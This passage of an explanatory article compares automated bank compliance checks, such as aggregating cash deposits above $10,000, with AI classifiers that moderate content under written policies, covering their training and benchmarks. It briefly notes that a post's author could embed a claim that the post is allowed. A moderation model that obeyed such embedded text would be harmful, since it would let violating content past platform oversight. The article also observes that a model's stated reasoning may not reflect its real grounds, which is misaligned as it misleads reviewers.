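# What automated regulatory compliance teaches about AI moderation from written policies

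## How a legal rule becomes an automatic check

Compliance automation is software that checks data, transactions or documents against legal or regulatory rules. Banks, insurers and brokers have used it for decades because the law requires them to examine far more transactions than their staff could read. Online platforms and AI companies face a similar problem. Each publishes a content policy, a written statement of what it allows and forbids, with definitions and exceptions, and must apply it to more posts, images or chatbot requests than moderators could review. Some now use a policy-conditioned classifier, an AI model that receives the policy and an item of content together and labels the item under that policy. Because the policy is supplied as ordinary text, a company can edit it without retraining the model.

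In both automated compliance and AI moderation, a machine has to apply a rule written for human readers to a particular case. Banks and their supervisors have long experience of how this goes wrong. A term turns out to have two meanings, the law changes but the code does not, false alarms overwhelm reviewers, or nobody can tell an auditor why the system cleared a payment two years ago. Some of these lessons should carry over directly to the people who build and use policy-reading classifiers. Others may not, because a bank's software executes code that a programmer wrote from the rule, while a classifier works from the rule's own words.

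### What the software does in a bank

Automated regulatory compliance is much older than the term "regtech", short for "regulatory technology". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularized the term in 2015, when it asked firms how it could encourage such tools, and vendors soon adopted it.

Regulatory reporting is the most mechanical of the main uses. The software collects figures from the firm's records, works out whether the firm must report, and fills in the form the authority prescribes. Reports on capital, securities trades and large cash payments work this way.

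Transaction monitoring software checks account activity for signs of money laundering or fraud. A typical check might pick out an account that receives dozens of small transfers within a week and then sends nearly all the money abroad. The software raises an alert, and an investigator reviews it and decides whether the bank should send the authorities a suspicious activity report. US institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, an average of 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

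Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and payees with government lists of people and organisations the firm may not deal with. The legal rule is short, but matching names is hard because one Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and thousands of innocent people may share it. Many systems therefore score how similar two names are and raise an alert when the score exceeds a cut-off.

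These uses differ in how much of the law the code contains. A reporting system can contain the legal test itself, including the exact dollar threshold. Nobody has such a test for suspicion, so a monitoring system checks for patterns that investigators have found worth examining, and a person makes the legal judgement. Content policies include both kinds of rule. A ban on links to forty listed websites is about as mechanical as a cash reporting rule, whereas a ban on harassment is much closer to a rule about suspicion.

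### Encoding, step by step

Encoding means translating a written rule into logic that a computer can execute. Programming is a fairly small part of it.

The work begins with a lawyer or compliance officer, who chooses the provision and marks out how far it extends. That is less obvious than it sounds, because the sentence that creates a duty often depends on a definition in one section, an exemption in another and a letter of guidance that an agency sent to somebody else twenty years ago. Next come the terms. Every word that affects the outcome needs a definition precise enough for two people to apply it in the same way, and where the law supplies none the firm has to write its own. (Researchers who have set several people to encode the same text have found that they often disagree.)

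An analyst then maps each defined term to a data field. "Deposit" becomes a transaction code, and "customer" becomes a number in the customer file. The team usually discovers at this stage that some fact the law depends on is missing from the database, is stored as free text, or has a slightly different meaning in the branch system than at head office. A programmer writes the conditions and exceptions after the mapping is done. Their order matters because an exception that runs too early can remove amounts that should have counted towards a total.

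Testers run the check on cases whose correct answers they already know, particularly cases just above or below a limit. The firm then deploys the check on live data and routes the alerts to people, with instructions on who may close an alert, who may overrule the system and what they must record when they do.

### A worked example: cash above $10,000

Since the 1970s, US financial institutions have had to report large cash transactions to the government. They file currency transaction reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to ABA Banking Journal, they filed 20.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 56,000 a day.

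The basic duty is one sentence in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. Under *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, an institution must report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer that involves more than $10,000 in currency. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch and $5,000 at another, neither deposit exceeds the limit, and the bank would have nothing to report under that sentence alone.

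A second provision, the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, changes the result. As in force on 13 August 2026, it treats all the bank's domestic branches as one institution. It also treats several cash transactions as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 during one business day. The customer's two deposits total $11,000, so the bank must file a report.

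The eCFR's *§ 1010.100 General definitions* defines the terms. Currency means coin and paper money, including foreign notes that circulate as legal tender, so the program needs an exchange rate as well as an amount. A transaction in currency involves the physical transfer of money from one person to another, which excludes cheques and wire transfers. "Person" covers companies, partnerships and trusts as well as human beings. Using these definitions, a programmer could write something like the following, much simplified.

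```
LIMIT = 10,000 dollars

for each cash transaction t at any US branch of the bank:
    leave t out if it involves an exempt customer
    t.day    = business_day(t)
    t.people = the person at the counter, plus on_behalf_of(t)

treat two records as one person wherever same_person(a, b) is true

for each person p and each day d:
    cash_in  = total paid in,  over all t with p in t.people and t.day = d
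    cash_out = total paid out, over all t with p in t.people and t.day = d
    if cash_in > LIMIT or cash_out > LIMIT:
        draft a report and send it to a reviewer
```

The last few lines are arithmetic, but a programmer can still get them wrong. With `>=` instead of `>`, the bank would report a customer who deposits $6,000 and $4,000, although a total of exactly $10,000 needs no report. But most of the law is in `business_day`, `on_behalf_of` and `same_person`, which the pseudocode names but doesn't define. Small changes in the facts, or in how the programmer writes those functions, can reverse the result.

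| The two cash movements | What counts together | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pays $6,000 and $5,000 into his own account at two branches on one business day | $11,000 in | Yes |
| The same, but the $5,000 goes into the night safe | $6,000 in, then $5,000 in the next business day | No |
| He pays in $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | $11,000 in | Yes |
| He pays in $6,000 and a friend pays $5,000 into his account | $11,000 in | Yes |
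| He pays $5,000 into his own account and $6,000 into his employer's | $11,000 in | Yes |
| Two independent companies with one owner pay in $6,000 and $5,000 through different employees | Nothing | No |
| The same two companies share an address and mix their funds | $11,000 in | Yes |
| He pays in $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 | Nothing | No |

Under the aggregation section, a deposit that arrives at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day. A program that groups transactions by calendar date would wrongly combine a daytime deposit with one made that night, and wrongly separate Saturday's cash from Monday's. The business day also depends partly on the bank, because the eCFR defines it as the day on which a bank routinely posts a transaction to the customer's account, as it normally tells its depositors. If one bank posts counter deposits the same day until three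 o'clock and another until five, a customer who pays in $6,000 at noon and $5,000 at four has made a reportable deposit only at the second bank.

Deciding whose money to count is harder. In its answers to frequent questions, FinCEN (2019) considered a case in which Tom Doe pays $6,000 into his personal account and Jane Smith then pays $5,000 into the same account. The bank's report has three sections on people, two for Doe (one as the person at the counter and one as the person for whom Smith acted) and one for Smith. A system that added up cash by depositor would find $6,000 and $5,000 and file no report. Adding up cash by account would catch this case but miss another. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes a person who puts $5,000 into his own account and, later that day, $6,000 into his employer's. The accounts have different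 owners, but the same person carried out both transactions, so the bank must report $11,000. The program therefore has to total the cash for each person, whether they carried out the transaction or someone else did it for them. The line with `t.people` does this.

The check also has to count the same cash only once. FinCEN presumes that a deposit into a joint account is made on behalf of everyone who holds it, so when John Smith deposits $5,000 into the account he shares with his wife and she deposits $7,000, the report has two sections for each of them. The amounts in those four sections add up to $24,000, although the couple deposited only $12,000. A programmer who inferred the rule from the report form could easily build a check that counts such deposits twice.

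Identity is the hardest of the three to automate. For individuals the problem is mostly clerical, such as when a woman has one customer record from before her marriage and another from after it. For companies it requires judgement. Under the 2012 guidance, a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even when they have the same owner. It may find otherwise if, say, the businesses share staff and an address, or one of them regularly pays the other's expenses. FinCEN declined to turn these signs into a formula, saying "there are no universal rules applicable to any situation". A programmer therefore can't write `same_person` for companies from the regulation. Instead, a bank employee can study the two businesses and record a yes or no in the customer file for the program to read. The check then runs automatically, but it relies on a person's earlier decision,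 which may be out of date.

The pseudocode still lacks the condition that the bank has to add the deposits together only if it has knowledge of the connection. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), a ruling for two banks in the same group, interpreted this as knowledge held by a partner, director, officer or employee, or by "any existing computer or manual system" that lets the bank add the deposits together. Another ruling concerned a money-transfer company whose customer used two of its agents on one day. Neither agent knew of the other's transaction, but FinCEN noted that the company knew of both.

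When a bank links its branch records, it gains knowledge, in the legal sense, that it did not have before, and so has a duty to report more. Software is normally written to fit a fixed rule, but here it helps determine what the rule covers. A bank can also have knowledge that is missing from its records. If a teller recognises the man paying $6,000 into his employer's account and remembers taking $5,000 from him that morning, the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, although its database may hold only two account numbers. The software cannot act on that knowledge until a procedure requires the teller to record who made each deposit.

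FinCEN's guidance contains many examples with dollar amounts and a stated outcome, which the bank can use to test the program with little change. Few rules come with so many worked examples. Even so, some details have no single right answer. When a customer splits $15,000 among three accounts, FinCEN says that whether to tick the report's box for multiple transactions depends on whether the bank's own procedures treat the three postings as separate, so two banks can give different answers and both be correct.

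A draft report then goes to a person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* is part of the manual that US bank examiners use. The FFIEC is the council through which the federal supervisors coordinate, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires the report. Examiners look at whether the bank's systems add up cash across the whole institution, and at the controls on its staff. Employees who complete the reports should generally not decide whether to file them, and a bank may require senior approval when staff override the aggregation software, with a later review of those overrides. An older version of the examination procedures, archived in 2009, had examiners confirm that tellers could not override the system at all. The electronic form does not accept a blank in certain critical fields, so a bank that lacks the information has to tick "unknown", which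 records the gap. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports*, the bank has 15 days to file and must keep a copy for five years.

The $10,000 figure may not last. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) notes that it dates from the 1970s and has never been adjusted for inflation. A bill in Congress, the STREAMLINE Act, would triple it to $30,000, and *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports pressure for an increase from both Republicans and Democrats. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The bill would change one line of the pseudocode, but the Treasury's idea would require a new data field and a new definition. For example, a programmer would need to know whether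 a customer who closed her account in 2015 and came back in 2024 has been with the bank for two years or for twenty.

### The classifier, and how to count its mistakes

A policy-conditioned classifier makes most of this code unnecessary because it takes the written policy as an input. Older moderation models are fixed-category classifiers, whose developers set the categories of violation in training and must retrain the model to change one. With the newer kind, a platform might send the sentence "Do not post a person's home address without their consent; business addresses are allowed", together with a post, and receive a label, often with a written rationale. Nobody has to map "home address" to a data field or write a function for consent, but the choices that function would have contained still have to be made. For example, a piano teacher who gives lessons in her living room has an address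 that is both home and business. If the policy doesn't cover her case, the model will decide it by interpreting the sentence anew for each post. The bank's programmer had to decide how to handle `on_behalf_of` before the system could run, but the author of a content policy can leave the equivalent question open without noticing, because the classifier will return a label anyway.

People judge a check by the same few measures whether it is code or a model. In a made-up example, a platform runs a classifier on 10,000 posts, and careful human reviewers have established which of them break the policy.

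| | Breaks the policy | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. A false positive is an item that the check flags although it does not break the rule, and there are 198 of them. Recall is the share of violations that the check flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two in three of the items a moderator reviews will therefore be harmless, even though the check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 2% of the items that follow the rule.

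The low precision comes from the base rate. On a test set in which half of the 10,000 posts break the policy, the same classifier will flag 4,500 real violations and 100 innocent posts, a precision of about 98%. Test sets often contain far more violations than live traffic does, because collecting thousands of harmless posts to find a handful of bad ones is expensive. A platform can therefore learn very little from a precision figure on such a set about what its moderators will see.

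All four measures also assume that somebody knows the right answer for each item, and the right answer under the rule can differ from the result the rule was meant to produce. For cash reports, a well-built aggregation check can have very high precision, because it mostly has to add up deposits and see whether they exceed $10,000. Yet GAO found that law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of the reports during the period it reviewed, while the number of filings had grown by about 62% since fiscal year 2002. An unread report on an $11,000 deposit is not a false positive, because the customer did deposit that amount and the regulation required the bank to report it.

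## How a policy-conditioned classifier reaches a verdict

A policy-conditioned classifier is a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The written rule is just part of its input text.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes the input as three pieces of text joined end to end.

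```
q = instruction + policy + content
```

The instruction sets the task and the form of the answer. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Developers arrange for the label to appear at a known place in the answer. The probabilities of the label tokens at that place then serve as the verdict:

```
P(label | instruction, policy, content)
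```

The vertical bar means "given". If the probability of "violation" reaches a chosen threshold, the software flags the item. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using items with known answers, so that the classifier meets a target such as 90% precision. The threshold works like the cut-off score in sanctions screening.

A fixed-category classifier estimates only P(label | content). Its developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled under some policy, and the model learns what the forbidden ones have in common. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. This matters less where the definition of forbidden content hardly changes, and companies still build detectors for a single kind of content. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child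 sexual abuse* announced one for child sexual abuse material in November 2026.

The two designs can overlap. Llama Guard 4 is a moderation model trained on a specific list of harms, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaced that list with the social network Bluesky's rules by changing a setting in the software that runs the model. So almost any language model can be given a new policy, but whether it follows the policy depends largely on its training.

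### Two posts on a marketplace

Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of prescription medicines but lets users discuss the prices of those medicines. The input for one post might look like this.

```
INSTRUCTION
Decide whether the post breaks the policy.
Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

The prescription medicines policy defines a prescription medicine as a drug that a pharmacy may supply only on prescription. It prohibits offering a prescription medicine for sale or exchange, but allows discussing what prescription medicines cost, including the name of a drug and its price.

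CONTENT
Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, box never opened. $15, can post today.
```

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar layout for its classifier: a definition, a list of what breaks the rule, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. The CoPE classifier, which the company Zentropi released, outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

A second user writes: "My pharmacy charged $15 for 20 capsules of amoxicillin last year and wants $40 now. Is anyone else seeing this?" The drug, the quantity and one of the prices are the same as in the first post, so a filter that looks for drug names near dollar signs would flag both. The language model processes the whole input, so the effect of "$15" on its answer depends on the surrounding words and the policy above them. The first user describes an unopened box and offers to send it, while the second asks about a pharmacy's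 prices. The model might give the label 1 a probability of 0.97 for the first post and 0.04 for the second (both figures are invented). With a threshold of 0.5, the marketplace would flag only the first.

Some models write out their reasoning before the final label. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a model with a slow mode that checks each policy rule in turn and marks it as hit, not hit or not applicable, with evidence. For the first post, it might write that amoxicillin is a prescription antibiotic, that the seller names a price and offers delivery, and that the exception for price discussion doesn't cover an offer. The written reasoning may not give the real grounds for the label.

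The model learned about amoxicillin from its training text, not from a list of prescription drugs. But the policy doesn't name a country, and pharmacies in some countries sell amoxicillin without a prescription. As with the piano teacher's address, the label will depend on something the policy doesn't specify, in this case which country's rules the training happened to favour.

Ordinary software then acts on the label. In an example from Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, the program sends the policy as the developer's instructions and the content as the user's message. The model returns a 0 or a 1 with the name of the category, and a few lines of code block the content or let it through. Keeping the policy separate from the content matters because the person who wrote the content could include a sentence claiming that it is allowed.

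Reasoning makes the threshold harder to use. Once the model has written "so this is an offer for sale", the label is practically settled, so its probability is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues found that moderation scores bunched near these two values. A platform that wants fewer false alarms would normally raise the threshold, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 does little when hardly any items score in that range.

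They tried two remedies. The first was to run the model several times on the same post and average the results. If four runs give 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, whereas any single run would have looked nearly certain. On one of Meta's tasks, averaging four runs raised recall (the share of violations caught) by 0.05 at 90% precision (nine in ten flags correct), and 32 runs did no better. The second was to have the model make a first decision, answer some smaller questions, such as whether the post contains a link, and then decide again. On a different task, this raised recall from 0.05 to 0.59 at the same precision.

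### Training a model to follow the policy

If developers trained a model on posts labelled under one policy, it could learn to label every post correctly without using the policy's text. The text would never change, so the post alone would be enough to predict the label. To prevent this, developers train the model on the same posts under policies that give them different labels.

Chakrabarti and colleagues call their version contradictory example training. For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. In some subjects they then made small edits to each, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which gave about 15 to 25 versions. One post can be a violation under the first version and acceptable under the second, and the model can get both right only by using the text. The method needs clear policies.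 Under a rule against "offensive content" a model can do well by guessing what most people find offensive, so the team required labels under a policy to agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is low if either of them is low.)

*SingGuard* applies the same idea at a larger scale. Its developers widened rules, narrowed them, added exemptions or changed the evidence a rule required, and worked out the correct label after each change. In the marketplace example, deleting the exception and banning all talk of drug prices would change the second post's label from 0 to 1. They also reworded and reordered the rules so that the model couldn't rely on a familiar title. The training set had about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 with images, too many for people to label, so other AI models did most of the labelling. On a set that people had labelled,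 this automatic process got the basic safe-or-unsafe label right more than 90% of the time, but many labels in a training set of about three million samples could still be wrong.

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One also built one of these models, which they describe in *ADAGUARD* (2026). They started from publicly available safety datasets whose labels are only category names. They had AI models write several descriptions of each category, varying the scope and wording, and then paired each input with some descriptions of its own category and some of other categories. They kept 20 categories out of training for a later test.

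Training on such data usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate finished answers, including their format. In reinforcement learning it writes several answers of its own to the same input, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training makes the better ones more likely. Both Capital One and Meta used a method that compares each reward with the others in its group:

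```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the model judges the amoxicillin listing four times and gets it right three times. The reward is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so training pushes the model away from the wrong answer more strongly than towards any single correct one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

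Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each improved ADAGUARD on policies it had not trained on, and the weaker starting model gained more. With Google's Gemma 4 E4B as the starting model, its F1 score rose from 74.8% to 76.5% after fine-tuning and to 80.1% after reinforcement learning. With the weaker model, from Nvidia, it rose from 26.8% to 46.3% and then to 64.5%.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues also wanted the model to reason only where it helps. During training, they compared its verdict with reasoning to its verdict without. The reward was highest when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lowest when it made a right verdict wrong. Near the end of training, when the Gemma version used reasoning, this corrected the verdict about 23% of the time and made it wrong about 17% of the time. Reasoning helped on balance, but much less than one might expect after reading a few persuasive explanations.

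SingGuard had a related problem. The model gives a quick label first and may then reason, and after fine-tuning its reasoning tended to justify the first label instead of checking it. The reinforcement stage therefore left the first token out of the update and rewarded the final answer. With slow reasoning, SingGuard reached 74.2% accuracy on rules that changed from case to case, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

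The strongest argument for reinforcement learning is that it needs few labels. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples. New expert reviewers take a couple of months to train, then produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. In one experiment, they kept only the 61 of 677 examples on which the model's attempts gave different answers. Training on those gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. The other examples probably added little because, in the formula above, an example contributes nothing when every attempt earns the same reward.

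However, rewarding the model for the right label also shrank its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some were an empty phrase followed by "true" or "false". No tool can check a line of moderation reasoning the way a compiler can reject a faulty line of code. The Meta team therefore added rewards for format and length, and had a second AI model or human reviewers grade the reasoning against a rubric. On one task, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.60 with one model and from 0.49 to 0.61 with another, though the test was so small that the margins of error overlapped.

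### Writing the policy for a machine

In the older arrangement, a policy team wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label examples, and engineers trained a model on the labels. If one annotator misread a sentence, thousands of other labels diluted the mistake. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, that this dilution is lost when the policy is placed directly in the model's input. The model works from that text alone, so the policy's wording affects every verdict.

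One experiment tested how much a policy's wording and format affect accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model at the time, classified 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists, using versions of the policy with roughly the same meaning. Accuracy was highest when the policy had sections and bullet points and lowest when it was wordy. Switching between plain text and data formats such as XML and JSON also changed the results.

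Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but gave different answers on some of the same requests. A team that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the edit had changed nothing, while some users would find that a request the system used to accept was now a violation. Someone editing a content policy therefore can't assume that changing a comma will leave the verdicts the same, whereas a bank's programmer can add a comment or rename a variable without changing which deposits the program reports.

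When the Spotify team added facts and examples that the policy had lacked, accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories. A longer policy therefore hurts accuracy when it says the same thing in more words, not simply because it is longer. The team also worried that policy writers would come to prefer rules that models handle well, such as neat lists, over rules that fit the problem.

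Many companies don't have a suitable written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. The company published policies that developers can paste into a classifier and adapt. They cover six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

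A model can also write the first draft of a policy. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Deep Policy Research, a system that starts from a one-sentence description of a subject. It searches the web for definitions and edge cases and turns the results into short rules, each with a condition and a decision. It then removes duplicates, settles conflicts in favour of better-supported rules, and sorts the remaining rules under headings. The headings show which sections are thin, and the next round of searches starts with those.

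The researchers judged each draft by how well a fixed model moderated with it. On a public OpenAI benchmark with five subjects, average F1 rose from 0.752 with the one-sentence description to 0.792 with the full draft for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B. Using six labelled examples instead of a policy gave worse results than the single sentence. The gains came mostly from subjects such as violence and self-harm, where one sentence leaves many cases unclear, and the draft made almost no difference for sexual content.

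A second test used real advertisements and a policy written by experts at an advertising company. The researchers replaced one section of the policy at a time.

| Section replaced | No section | One sentence | Machine draft | Experts' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Exploitative ads | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive ads | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |
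| Finance claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |

By F1 score, the draft came close to the experts on the first two subjects and fell far short on finance claims. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to company-specific compliance language and detailed disclaimer patterns, which a web search is unlikely to find. A marketplace could probably get a decent first draft on prescription medicines this way, but not the exceptions its lawyers have agreed with licensed pharmacies.

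### How accurate the verdicts are

The best-known public model of this type is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI developed it from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which was trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgements. The smaller of the two versions has 21 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, according to its model page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The larger has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion.

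*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of OpenAI's main internal test. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy.

| Model | Items right under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
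| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

Policy training raised the open models' scores by 11 to 14 points, and the smaller model matched gpt-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI describes as much larger.

A score of 46% can reflect high accuracy on each policy, because a case counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If a model is right about each of ten policies 92.6% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in 0.926^10, or about 46%, of cases. The same score would require 85.7% accuracy on each of five policies, or 96.2% on each of twenty. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on each. The errors probably aren't independent either, and if they cluster on the same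 difficult posts, the accuracy per policy is lower than these figures.

Such a strict test makes sense because a useless classifier can score well when each judgement is counted separately. If there are ten policies and each post breaks exactly one of them, a classifier that always answers "no violation" would be right on 90% of the separate judgements but would score zero on OpenAI's measure.

The models differ much less when they apply a single policy. On a moderation dataset OpenAI published in 2022, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for Safety Reasoner and 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of questions people had asked a chatbot, the two gpt-oss-safeguard versions scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below the other two models.

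OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform with a stable rule and a large archive of past decisions may therefore be better off with the older design. The results for CoPE also suggest that the ability to follow a policy helps mainly when the policy differs from the usual one. On Ethos, a public hate speech benchmark, CoPE had an F1 of 84%, while Llama Guard 3, a fixed-category classifier, had 83%. On its developers' own hate speech test, which used policies of varying strictness, CoPE scored 91% and Llama Guard 3 scored 74%.

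These scores date from 2025, and developers have released several competitors since. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared ADAGUARD with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and older models on five public benchmarks and their own test of unseen policies.

| Model and setting | F1, all tests | F1, unseen policies | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 90.5% | 86.7% | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 82.0% | 77.7% | 63.0 s |
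| ADAGUARD, reasons when it seems useful | 90.3% | 88.2% | 7.5 s |
| ADAGUARD, no reasoning | 89.3% | 86.6% | 2.6 s |
| WildGuard, fixed categories | 78.7% | 77.5% | 1.4 s |

ADAGUARD nearly matched a model about five times its size. More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower and less accurate, so a platform shouldn't assume that the setting with the most reasoning is the safest. The scores in the column for unseen policies need some caution, because the same automatic process produced that test and ADAGUARD's training data. WildGuard also scored 77.5% on the test even though it was built around fixed categories, so a model can apparently pass much of it by recognising harmful content in general.

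Other results from 2026 also depend heavily on the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes an unrelated model with nearly the same name, which checks the recorded behaviour of AI agents against a user's rules. Its four-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on one set of custom policies and 71.8% on another. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard on whole policies and then on one rule at a time, and the model did much better with a single rule. That fits the low scores on OpenAI's all-or-nothing measure, because a model given a long policy must also find the relevant rules and work out how they interact.

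### What a verdict costs

Judging one rule at a time multiplies the work. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* applied Bluesky's policy with a small model called Shieldstral by running it ten times on every post, once for each label. Even a single verdict from a reasoning model takes a lot of computation, since the model may write hundreds of tokens to produce the one that gives the verdict. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power in some of its launches.

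Several newer models try to reduce the time spent reasoning. SingGuard has a mode that reasons only when the probability of its first label is too low. CoPE answers without reasoning, in under a fifth of a second. Its successor, CoPE-B-A4B, can take in policies and content of up to 256,000 tokens, about the length of several novels. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that first picks the applicable policy from an editable tree and then judges the item under it. The two steps together take about 0.24 seconds, and the model was 93.7% accurate on 7,033 test cases. It chose the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time. When it chooses the wrong branch, it judges the item under the wrong rule.

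Speed may now matter more than accuracy when a company chooses between a specialised classifier and a general model. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise chatbots, found no significant difference in detection between the best of each type on content moderation. The specialised classifiers' practical advantage was that they answered faster.

OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over all content and sends only the items they flag to the reasoning model. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it tunes these classifiers for high recall, because the reasoning model never receives what they miss. If the classifiers flag 95% of violations and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

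This arrangement also limits how freely a company can edit its policy if the filters are ordinary fixed-category classifiers, because they don't take the policy text as input. Suppose the marketplace has a filter for medicines and then adds contact lenses to its list of banned goods. The reasoning model could apply the new rule at once, but it will receive hardly any contact lens listings until an engineer changes the filter.

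## Vague terms and disagreement about meaning

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule ties the outcome to facts people can check, such as a cash total above $10,000, so most people who apply it reach the same answer. A standard, such as "undue hardship" or "reasonable care", leaves the outcome to the judgement of whoever applies it. In a content policy, a ban on forty listed websites is a rule, while a ban on harassment is closer to a standard.

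Experiments suggest that giving the rules to software and leaving the standards to people is harder than it sounds, because even a rule that looks exact leaves some questions open, and programmers often settle them without noticing.

### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

In a paper that Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered, Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. They gave all the programmers the same data, from a sensor that recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, yet the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The results varied this much even though speeding is a strict liability offence, which means that a driver who exceeded the limit is liable whatever the reason. An algorithm would therefore seem to need only the driver's speed and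 the limit, as a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog observed. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes the programmers as computer science students and gives the limit as 55 miles per hour.

*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013), the researchers' own account, describes one choice the programmers faced. The sensor took readings continuously, so a driver who sped for a minute produced a long string of them. A programmer could count each reading as a separate offence or the whole string as one. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and records 54, 56, 57, 58, 55, 57, 61, 62, 56 and 54 miles per hour (invented figures).

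| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above 55 | 7 |
| One for each unbroken run above 55 | 2 |
| One for each unbroken run above 60, allowing a margin of 5 | 1 |
| One for each unbroken run above 65, allowing a margin of 10 | 0 |

A police officer with a speed gun took one reading and wrote one ticket, so nobody had to decide when several readings count as one violation. The officer also decided whether to stop a driver going 57. With continuous measurement, the programmer has to write rules for both decisions. The cash reporting rule avoids the same gap through its aggregation provision, which tells a bank when to treat several deposits as one.

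Content policies rarely have a provision like that. If a user pastes the same insult under forty posts in a minute, a platform can count one violation or forty. If the platform suspends accounts after three violations, the count determines whether the user keeps their account, even if every moderator agrees that the insult breaks the policy.

### Three coders and a copyright act

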